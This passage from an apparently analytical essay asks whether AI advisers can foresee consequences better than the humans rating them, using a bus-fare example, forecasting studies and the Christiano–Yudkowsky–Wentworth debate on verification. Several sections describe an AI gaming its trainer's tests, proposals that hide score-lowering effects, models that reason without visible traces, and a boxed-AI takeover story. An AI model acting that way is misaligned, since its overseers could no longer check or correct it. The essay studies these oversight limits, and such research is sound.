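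Barak and Edelman illustrate the claim by sketching how much skill an almost optimal forecast requires at each horizon. The required skill is low for the near future and rises as the horizon lengthens and there is more to take into account. Beyond some point, events become unpredictable, and the best available forecast is a simple rule of thumb that requires little skill. Sophisticated forecasters beat simple ones by a wide margin at first, but their lead shrinks as both approach the accuracy of that rule. Barak and Edelman call the curve a cartoon and did not fit it to data.

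They find a similar idea in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters. Tetlock recommends skipping questions so regular that a rule of thumb will do, and questions so unpredictable that no method beats guessing. Effort improves forecasts most on the questions in between.

Barak and Edelman cite cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations. They reason that if processing information were the key to long-term strategy, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

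| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

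Leaders score lower than doctors and economists on average, even though the heads of large companies earn about three times as much. Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer chief executives, since companies that pay so much for a chief executive would have a strong incentive to correct it.

The table is weak evidence about forecasting. It contains no forecasts, so it can't show whether high scorers predict the distant future better than low scorers. The whole pattern could arise because medical schools select students for academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for other qualities. AI Impacts makes the related point that the averages would look the same if people with high scores tended to have less of something else that leaders need, such as charisma.

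Chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest companies to 0.85 at the largest. Barak and Edelman's argument implies the opposite. They count the number of people involved as part of what makes a goal long-term, so by their measure the heads of the largest companies should need test-taking ability least. The whole table also covers less than one standard deviation, so it is weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

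Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make a more testable argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think chess gives people the wrong intuition about AI. Machines beat people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, but few real tasks do. They argue that in many other areas the irreducible error, which no predictor can eliminate, is high and people are already close to it.

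Narayanan and Kapoor name forecasting as one such area. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Forecasting tournaments can test this directly, although the prediction leaves some room for argument because, as they admit, they don't know how much allowance to make for small human failings such as poor calibration. But poor calibration is still a forecasting error, so an AI that avoids it has a real advantage.

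The prediction implies that trained forecasters have so little avoidable error that no AI working from the same facts could do much better. But an AI can read twenty thousand news reports where a person reads twenty, so Narayanan and Kapoor also have to assume that the extra reports would add little.

Even if they are right, an AI could have a large foresight advantage over most raters, who are not trained forecasters working in teams. The transport official in the bus example had an avoidable error of 0.09, and an adviser no better than a good human team would still have a large advantage over that official. The city could remove most of that advantage by training its officials or hiring the team. If the prediction holds, the advantage over raters should stop growing once the AI reaches the level of the best people, and spending money could close the gap.

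Elections are also unusually well documented. Forecasters have polls, past results and a fixed date, and they rarely have to predict the effects of an action no one has taken before. Even if people are near the limit of foresight for elections, they could be far from it for a new kind of fare scheme.

### Ways around chaos

AI Impacts published the pinball analysis but rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It argues that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. It thinks their argument suggests a smaller difference in skill than one might expect, but doesn't show that the difference is close to zero.

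AI Impacts also corrects the sketch. At long horizons, the benefit of additional intelligence falls, but the skill needed for the best possible forecast doesn't have to, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is difficult. For example, a thirty-year forecast of bus ridership might rely on what happened in similar cities, but choosing those cities takes skill.

A more basic problem with the argument is that agents can choose plans that don't depend on anything chaotic. Professional pinball players do this, as Heninger describes, so the twelve-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit their score. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the disks when they can.

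A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, arguing that an AI needs only one successful long-term strategy to gain an advantage over people, so showing that such strategies usually fail isn't enough. The objection is valid, though limited. An agent that searches through thousands of plans will look for the unusual ones whose results it can foresee, and the average predictability of plans is a poor guide to how predictable those are.

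However, plans that avoid chaos are often easier for everyone to forecast. A spectator can see what the ramp shot is for, and the rater of a bus scheme can predict the effect of an extra lane more easily than that of a clever advertising campaign. If an agent restricts itself to predictable plans, its own errors shrink, but the rater's may shrink too. The agent keeps its advantage only where predicting a plan's effects takes an understanding of the plan that the rater lacks, as can happen with a long computer program or a complicated contract.

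Chaos does rule out plans that rely on predicting a long chain of small effects. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence confined to a box. The AI says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends with the AI in control of the world. Such a plan would depend at some point on something no one can predict, so a rater need not worry that a harmless-looking sentence conceals one.

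Agents that can keep acting can also correct their course. In Heninger's game, a player who can measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. If the player could also nudge the ball before each bounce, the error would grow to only half a millimetre by the next disk, where the player could measure and nudge again, and the ball could go on bouncing indefinitely. Fast, crude corrections can therefore keep the ball in play longer than even atomic precision at the launch. AI Impacts notes that people can similarly control the weather in part by seeding clouds, though they would have to adjust their methods every day as new uncertainties grew.

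An agent that will keep making corrections can foresee some results that would otherwise be unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature at noon on a particular day three months from now, but anyone who knows how a thermostat is set can forecast the temperature indoors. In the same way, if the bus adviser intends to adjust fares every month until ridership is up by 10%, it can predict that result with some confidence, while an official who thinks the fares are fixed can't. The adviser's advantage comes almost entirely from knowing its own intentions rather than from understanding cities better.

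This kind of advantage could grow with capability, because more capable agents can steer more things. The official can remove it by learning what the adviser is aiming for, if the adviser tells the truth. The official can also get feedback from early ticket counts. Only an agent that continues to act after the rating can steer. If the adviser has no part in the scheme after making one recommendation, the chaos between the recommendation and its effects limits the adviser's foresight as much as anyone else's.

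The remaining way around chaos is to predict averages instead of details. Nobody can predict where a particular pinball will be after twelve bounces, but a physicist can work out what share of a thousand launches will still be between the disks. Heninger and Johnson say that such statistics are often predictable in simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could predict them better than people can. In a talk, Lorenz (1972) suggested that weekly average temperatures and total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than full weather patterns.

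Most ratings depend on averages. The transport official needs to know roughly how many passengers will catch the 8:15 bus, not which ones. Even if individual decisions are as unpredictable as pinballs, they can largely cancel out over a million journeys, so the pinball limit doesn't carry over to ridership. City planners also work to keep traffic smooth, as AI Impacts notes, which makes a city more predictable than its parts.

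Heninger and Johnson describe two ways that averages can fail too. In some systems, the statistics change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they started. For example, a small early difference could decide whether nearly everyone in a town ends up driving or taking the bus. The average over many past towns would then be a poor forecast for a particular town. Financial markets are also hard to forecast because people who spot a pattern trade on it until it disappears.

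### Short, middle and long horizons

Chaos limits foresight once errors have had time to multiply, and calendar time is only a rough guide to when that happens. Over three weeks, errors grow far more in a forecast of a rainstorm than in a forecast of movement in the Earth's mantle. A more useful horizon for comparing agent and rater would be the number of times the relevant errors double between the action and its effect.

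Over a few doublings, unpredictability does not limit an agent's advantage over an unaided rater. A club player will struggle to understand a queen sacrifice that wins in twelve moves, but the rules of chess involve no chance. In most software, too, the effect of a change follows from the code. In such cases, the agent's advantage can grow until it makes almost no mistakes. Raters have to rely on testing, which is often possible when effects come quickly or when someone has found a good early measure. A bridge has to stand for decades, for example, but engineers can check its stability before construction, as Barak and Edelman point out.

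In the middle range, the rater's predictions have become too inaccurate to be useful, but the agent's have not. Barak and Edelman's argument and the argument for a growing advantage both apply here. A more capable agent can extend this range, but in a chaotic system each doubling of its precision adds only the time an error takes to double, and in a system like Lorenz's atmosphere each successive doubling adds less time than the last. The range may well be wider for social questions, because much of a forecaster's error comes from misunderstanding causes rather than from imprecise measurement. For example, the commonly used fare elasticities are too low for long-run effects.

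At very long horizons, the agent's and the rater's forecasts of details converge. If only the success rate of similar schemes still matters after thirty years, the agent can do better than the rater only by estimating that rate better. So the argument from unpredictability seems right for effects that reach the distant future through many people's unpredictable choices, and a more capable agent should be little better at predicting them.

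Some actions do not depend on such a chain. Suppose the adviser drafts a thirty-year contract with a bus company, and one clause lets the company double its charges after year twenty-five. An adviser that understands the clause can foresee that the city will probably have to pay the higher charges, even though nobody can forecast who will run the city by then or how people will travel. An official who read the contract too quickly could not foresee this.

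## The argument that checking a predicted consequence is easier than predicting it

The official who missed the clause in the bus contract could have confirmed it in a minute if the adviser had pointed to it. Finding it without help meant reading the whole contract and knowing what to look for. When an agent has already stated a consequence, a rater only has to judge whether the statement is right.

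If checking a predicted consequence were always much easier than predicting it, an agent could foresee far more than its rater and still receive accurate scores. The agent's advantage in foresight would matter for training only where it remained after the rater had checked the agent's predictions, and that remaining advantage could stay small however capable the agent became.

### Quick to check and slow to find

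The model for this argument comes from computer science. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a team needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while a visitor can quickly see whether the site works.

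NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Barak and Edelman argue that even a very complex AI system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI adviser that recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. They contrast this with an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation, so the company would have to follow it blindly.

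Their example of such a strategy is a queen sacrifice in chess, which shows where the computer science model fails. A completed sudoku is its own proof, but a sacrifice may have no short proof, because the engine needs an answer to everything the opponent might do. Suppose the attack takes twelve moves, the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, and the engine writes down its answer to every one. The player rating the move would still have 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, sequences to check. Strong players can skip most of them because, unlike weak players, they can see which replies are hopeless.

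Barak and Edelman expect few real plans to be like this, because they think the world is too unpredictable for elaborate branching strategies to succeed. They may be right, but this is a guess about which plans work, and nothing in the theory of NP supports it.

### The dispute between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Yudkowsky claims that people can't judge a powerful AI's output by inspecting it. In particular, he thinks no plan is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before carrying it out. Christiano replied that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that general relativity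 fits the known observations far more easily than they could have invented it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* likewise calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

Several of Christiano's examples involve testing a finished product, such as a buyer running programs on a new chip. Rating a plan before anyone carries it out is more like approving the chip from its blueprints. Christiano thinks approving the blueprints is also almost certainly easier than designing the chip, but admits to having less first-hand experience of it.

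John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the intuition comes from a biased sample, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Christiano answers that a rater can refuse the difficult cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth thinks this works badly against a producer who wants to deceive, since the producer will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't, and the customer will never think to reject those.

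The two then argued about security flaws in software. Christiano grants that it is extremely hard to show that a program has no flaws, because an attacker can hide one anywhere and so a defender has to check the whole program. But once someone points to a real flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Christiano had looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disagreements by having someone carry out the attack.

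Wentworth also argues that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to ask. A customer who can't program can see whether an app runs, but may not think to ask whether other programmers will be able to modify it next year. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his disagreement with Christiano about checking accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI.

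They seem to be right about different claims. Checking the claim "this plan will have the following effect" is like checking a flaw that someone has pointed out in a program, while checking "this plan has no serious bad effects" is like checking that the program has no flaws. A rater needs to judge both claims to score a plan accurately. Sending back every doubtful plan would also reject many good ones.

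### Four predictions about the flat fare

Suppose the bus adviser predicts that the flat fare will raise ridership by 10% and shows its working. The city has 100,000 bus trips each weekday. Half are short trips that already cost $2, and half are long trips whose fare would fall from $4 to $2. In other cities, each 10% cut in fares has raised trips by about 4%, so halving the fare should raise long trips by about 20%. That makes 10,000 extra trips, or 10% of the total. The adviser may have searched hundreds of studies to find this argument, but the official can look up the fares and trip counts, read the relevant studies and redo the calculation in an afternoon.

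The official must still forecast whether passengers in this city will respond like passengers elsewhere, but this is one narrow forecast instead of a broad one, and checking the argument is much easier than finding it. A more capable adviser might produce longer arguments, which would take longer to check and be less reliable. If the official is 90% sure of each of five steps, and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of being sound. Still, the work of checking grows with the length of the argument, not with the size of the search that found it.

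An adviser might instead name an early sign, such as a 4% rise in ridership within a month. If the true probability of success is 0.3, as before, and the sign appears in 80% of schemes that succeed and 30% of those that fail, the official should raise the probability to 0.53 when the sign appears and lower it to 0.11 when it doesn't. The official's expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.17. This limited improvement depends on knowing how reliable the sign has been in the past. Training on the sign would also favour schemes that produce it without lasting success, for instance by giving away tickets in the first month.

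If the adviser states only that there is a 40% chance of a 10% rise next year, the official has nothing to inspect. To check the number, the official has to make a new forecast and compare the two, which repeats the adviser's task.

The asymmetry disappears for an effect that the adviser never mentions, because the official has no claim to check and must discover the effect unaided. For example, the flat fare might fill buses on the outskirts, so that schoolchildren waiting nearer the centre can't get on. Asking the adviser to confirm that there are no other important effects doesn't help much, because there is usually no short proof of that, just as there was no short proof that a cat picture contains no hidden message. A critic, human or AI, might find the effect and turn it into a claim that the official can check.

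An omission can also make an argument wrong even if all its steps are correct. The calculation above assumes that the buses have room for 10,000 more passengers. If the buses are already full, an official who checks every number will still reach the wrong conclusion.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction between research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods and conceptual research, which they can't evaluate in those ways. It is most optimistic about automating the first kind. If a more capable agent foresees more effects of its proposals and explains them all, a person rating the proposals can check many of those effects. But training on the rater's scores tends to favour proposals that leave out the effects that would lower the score.

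### Trusting long forecasts because short ones were right

Christiano calls information accessible if a developer can check an AI's answers about it directly, or if training the AI on questions with checkable answers also leads it to answer other questions correctly, which he calls transfer. He calls all other information inaccessible. For example, a developer can check a prediction of what Alice will say but not a claim about what she is thinking, and can check what a bank statement shows more easily than who really controls the money.

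Nobody can check a thirty-year forecast during a training process that lasts months, so trusting one means trusting that accuracy on shorter forecasts transfers to longer ones. Christiano finds this kind of transfer "kind of dicey" and doesn't know whether long-range predictions are accessible. Transfer would clearly work in some cases, such as if an AI predicted tomorrow by running an accurate physical simulation of the world and could run the same simulation for longer.

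Suppose one model of the city assumes that the flat fare raises ridership by 10% at once and has no further effect. Another assumes the same immediate rise, plus two percentage points a year as people sell their cars and move closer to bus routes. The two forecasts differ by less than 0.2 points after a month, which bad weather could easily hide, and by 10 points after five years. An adviser with an excellent record on monthly forecasts could be using either model.

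A developer could test an AI's five-year forecasts on the past by giving it only old data and comparing its forecasts with what happened. But Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that this is difficult without knowing what was in the AI's training data, since it may have read about the outcome. Waiting five years to check the forecasts isn't practical either, because developers will have replaced the AI by then.

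### Forecasts that contradict each other

A rater can also compare an agent's forecasts with each other, which requires no outcome and works at any horizon. Let A be the event that ridership rises by at least 10%, and B the event that the scheme stays within budget. The adviser gives A a probability of 0.6, B a probability of 0.5, and both together a probability of 0.05. In 100 such cities, ridership would rise in 60 and the budget would hold in 50. That makes 110 successes in 100 cities, so at least ten cities must have both. In general,

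P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

and here the right-hand side is 0.10. At least one of the three forecasts is wrong, and the official can know this without knowing anything about buses.

A gambler who could trade $1 bets at these odds would certainly profit. The gambler sells a bet on A for 60 cents and a bet on B for 50 cents, then buys a bet on both for 5 cents, leaving $1.05. If only one event happens, the gambler pays out $1. If both happen, the gambler pays out $2 and collects $1. If neither happens, the gambler pays nothing. The gambler keeps at least 5 cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

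Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this kind of check on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. But on 0.6% of the boards that the researchers rotated or mirrored, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, then lowered the estimate to 0% after the move was played. A beginner can see that one of those numbers must be wrong. When the researchers let the engine search eight times as many positions, it made between 3 and 6.6 times fewer such errors, so raters have fewer errors to catch as the engine improves.

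The same researchers asked two language models forecasting questions. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A total that can only rise (or a record that can only fall) does so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
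| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model was more consistent on every rule, but only slightly more consistent on Bayes' rule, the most complicated one. Complicated checks may therefore still find errors once models can pass the simple ones.

More recent studies disagree about how much inconsistency remains. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already deal reliably with betting markets whose outcomes exclude or contain one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. By betting against a model's answers, a gambler could guarantee a profit of 0.2% to 20% of the total stake, depending on the model. One model became significantly less consistent when the request mentioned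 that the sender's phone battery was at 70%. But the same model was almost perfectly consistent when it saw all fourteen questions at once, so differences in how the questions were asked may explain much of the disagreement between studies. A rater who wants to catch contradictions should ask related questions separately, so that the model can't adjust its answers to fit each other.

Consistency is a fairly good guide to which models forecast well. Paleka and colleagues compared models' violations of ten consistency rules with their Brier scores on two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for a rule linking conditional probabilities, but 0.14 and −0.24 for a rule about "A or B". Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy, though some of their models may have seen the stock prices used in the study during training.

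Consistency is a poor guide to whether a particular forecast is right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% passes any consistency check.

The three bus forecasts show how little a repair can achieve. The smallest change that makes them consistent moves each by about 0.017, to 0.583 for A, 0.483 for B and 0.067 for both. This lowers the total squared error whatever happens, but the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0008. If the true probability of A is 0.3, the adviser's avoidable error on A falls only from 0.09 to 0.08, even though the official can no longer find a contradiction.

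Experiments also suggest that making forecasts more consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's forecasts until they were harder to bet against. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling forecasts by GPT-5.1. Replacing them with the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them made them perfectly consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4.0%.

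Yuan and colleagues had more success when they trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A contradiction shows that there is an error, and the reasoning helps to find it. This is consistent with the difference between seeing the adviser's calculation and seeing only its 40% estimate. Conversely, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which training on real outcomes made forecasts more consistent.

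These checks are most attractive for distant events, because no other check is available. Andrews and Sarkar asked about daily stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7% to 0.8% of the stake, compared with 0.2% for the next day. But an adviser that wrongly assumes fares have no long-run effect could still give perfectly consistent forecasts for the next thirty years. Fluri and colleagues warn of another difficulty with predictions that influence their own outcomes. If the adviser forecasts overcrowding and the official orders more buses, the overcrowding may never happen. More than one forecast could also prove correct once people act on it.

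Greater capability may also weaken the checks. Christiano worries that an AI that understands its training well enough could learn to give whatever answers pass the trainer's tests, including tests of consistency. The rater would then find fewer contradictions, though the AI's forecasts would be no more honest.

### Proofs and forecasts

In mathematics, a rater can check a proof completely if it is written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker tests whether every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however clever or dishonest the author was. Human readers are less reliable. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, and a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step immediately.

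An AI can therefore become much better than its rater at finding proofs without the rater becoming any worse at recognising valid ones. The rater still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but a longer proof doesn't make that harder.

A program can check the adviser's arithmetic in the same way, from the halved fare to the 10,000 extra trips. But it has to assume that passengers in this city will respond like passengers elsewhere, because logic alone can't establish that. A more capable adviser may well make better assumptions of this kind, but the official can't confirm them by inspecting the argument.

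## The argument that raters with AI help can keep up

Another AI may be able to check what the official can't check alone. Better AI would then improve both the advisers and the help available to their raters. If so, the lead that matters is an AI's lead over an assisted rater, not over someone working alone.

Barak and Edelman rest much of their case on a comparison with chess. A chess player faces the engine alone, but people running a company or a country can use every tool they have, including AI. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have played out. They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. Barak and Edelman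 doubt that the all-AI firm would have a significant advantage, because they expect most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, which both firms can use.

This comparison doesn't fit ratings well. A five-year ridership forecast is not short-term work in their sense, because the official can't judge it until five years have passed. Short-term AI could collect fare studies and run simulations, but the official would still have to make the long-range judgement. They answer that better long-range judgement is worth little in an unpredictable world. That is plausible for a thirty-year forecast, but much less plausible for a five-year one.

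In Christiano's version of the argument, developers build the rater's assistant from the same AI as the agent, so the assistant should learn whatever the agent learns about distant effects. This version doesn't depend on unpredictability.

### What an assistant does for a rater

Suppose the official has such an assistant. Before looking at the adviser's forecast, the official writes down a 0.6 chance that the flat fare will raise ridership by 10%. The assistant reads the occupancy records and makes its own forecast, also without seeing the adviser's. It then reads the adviser's argument and finds an assumption that buses have spare seats at rush hour. The official can now look up how often full buses left people waiting last month, and what happened in other cities whose buses were full. After looking these up, the official settles on a forecast and scores the proposal.

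How much this helps depends on how far the official is willing to move. Let p be the true probability, r the official's first forecast and a the assistant's. If the official moves a fraction w of the way towards the assistant, the final forecast is r + w(a − r). When the assistant is exactly right, so that a = p, the official's remaining avoidable error is

(1 − w)²(r − p)²

When r is 0.6 and p is 0.3, moving halfway cuts the error by three quarters, from 0.09 to about 0.02. An official who ignores the assistant keeps the whole error however good the assistant becomes, while one who copies it removes the whole error here but will also copy its mistakes in other cases. The official has to choose w without knowing whether the assistant is right.

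### One network for planner and supervisor

In December 2022, Christiano debated this idea with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour described a person and a supervising AI who can judge plans whose effects appear within a day. A planning AI trained on their ratings learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will go wrong much later, and the person and the supervising AI approve it.

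Christiano replied that the story leaves out how the planner gained this ability. It can't have learned by carrying out years-long plans, since it hadn't carried out any. Perhaps it reasoned deductively, or learned to predict one step ahead and did so repeatedly. Either method could help a supervisor too. Christiano kept asking for a mechanism that would improve the planner but not the supervisor, and nobody in the discussion gave a clear one.

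In the design they discussed, a single neural network acts as both planner and supervisor. As planner, it proposes actions, and people score their expected consequences. As supervisor, it answers questions such as how turning on a machine will affect the temperature of a room, and people score the accuracy of its answers. The supervisor helps people with both kinds of scoring. If the planner runs a calculation or an experiment, the supervisor receives the result.

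The goal is Christiano's informed oversight, in which the supervisor's answers are at least as accurate as the beliefs implicit in the planner's proposals. If the bus adviser's proposal implies a 0.3 chance of success, the supervisor should report 0.3 or a more accurate estimate. The adviser would then have no predictive advantage over an official who trusted the supervisor, however capable the adviser became.

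Christiano argued that training should find this solution, because reporting the planner's beliefs is always an option and training will favor another option only if it scores better. Another option may well score better, because people have to score answers about five-year effects long before the five years are up, and a plausible wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge in *Debate update* that where nobody can check the truth, any incentive scheme is likely to reward plausible answers over honest ones. Christiano told Alfour that his own research concentrates on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor's answers don't use that understanding.

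Sharing a network therefore gives the supervisor access to the planner's knowledge without giving it a reason to report that knowledge. A rater may not be able to find omissions by reading the planner's written reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are solving harder problems without visible reasoning.

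Alfour was more worried about knowledge outside the network. A planner that keeps notes online, uses tools and builds other programs becomes part of a larger system, and a supervisor inside the original network may see less and less of what that system is doing. Christiano agreed that the usual training methods don't address this, but thought Alfour still had to explain why, if people can align the planner, the planner couldn't align whatever it builds. On the narrower question of foresight, Alfour's objection does show that the supervisor can keep up only if it sees the planner's notes and tools as well as sharing its network.

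### People forecasting with AI

This argument fails if raters can't make good use of an assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Others could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group had a much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

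The good assistant reduced people's error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one reduced it by 28%. Yet the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse than the good one's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of arrivals by 471%, while the good one overestimated it by 20%.

Part of this result comes from one unusual question, which asked for Bitcoin's network hash rate, a measure of computing power that many participants may have confused with Bitcoin's price. The poor assistant encouraged higher answers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through a forecast with a model that uses numbers may itself help. Their experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it how using either assistant compares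 with working alone.

This result is mixed for the argument that raters can keep up. People benefited from help, but most of the benefit didn't depend on how good the assistant was. If that holds more generally, making the assistant more accurate will improve the rater's forecasts only slightly, while the agent will get the full benefit of a similar improvement in its own accuracy.

A pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), allows a more direct comparison because it also scored the AI models on their own. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting site, that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and the others used one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini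 3 Pro. Ming later grouped the people who had AI by how they had worked.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
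| Polymarket's own odds | – | 0.035 |

The assisted people averaged about 0.136, weighted by group size. Giving people access to the AI reduced its lead over them only slightly, from about 0.09 to about 0.08.

People who used AI to check an earlier guess did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. This result should worry a city most, because a busy official would probably use AI the same way. Ming attributes it to people using the model to support their own view rather than to challenge it. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat every model, which shows that an assisted rater can in principle predict as well as the models. But those nine could have come from as few as three teams, and Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, so they might have been unusually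 good forecasters with any tool.

Ming also gave 30 people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%. Those who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10, so officials may refuse to use an assistant designed to prevent deference.

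In some conditions, a person may have nothing to add to an automated forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with AI help to chess. By their account, a human partner could help a chess engine win from about 1994 to 2004, but engines then became much stronger than people. If forecasting follows the same path, assisted raters will eventually do best by leaving the forecasting to the assistant.

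### Weaker assistants and shared mistakes

An assistant can be less accurate than the forecast it is meant to improve and still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. Let e be the error of an existing forecast (the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) and d the amount by which the assistant's forecast differs from it. Moving a fraction λ of the way to the assistant gives an expected Brier score of

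E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

This is lowest when λ = −E[de]/E[d²], and the improvement is then

(E[de])²/E[d²]

In this formula, the assistant's contribution depends on whether its disagreements with the existing forecast tend to point toward the actual outcome. The assistant's own accuracy isn't a term in the formula. An assistant that perfectly copies the existing forecast adds nothing.

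Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared four language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The existing forecasts came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model had a Brier score about 25% worse than those forecasts, but combining the models with the forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. The models contributed more where few people had traded or forecast, which is encouraging for an official who forecasts alone.

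The models helped most when they forecast independently. Showing them the existing forecast first cut the possible improvement roughly in half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The official should therefore get the assistant's forecast before showing it the adviser's.

The method also requires a record of earlier questions with known outcomes, which Tiwari and colleagues used to work out how much weight to give each source. An official who rates five-year effects has no such record for the current assistant.

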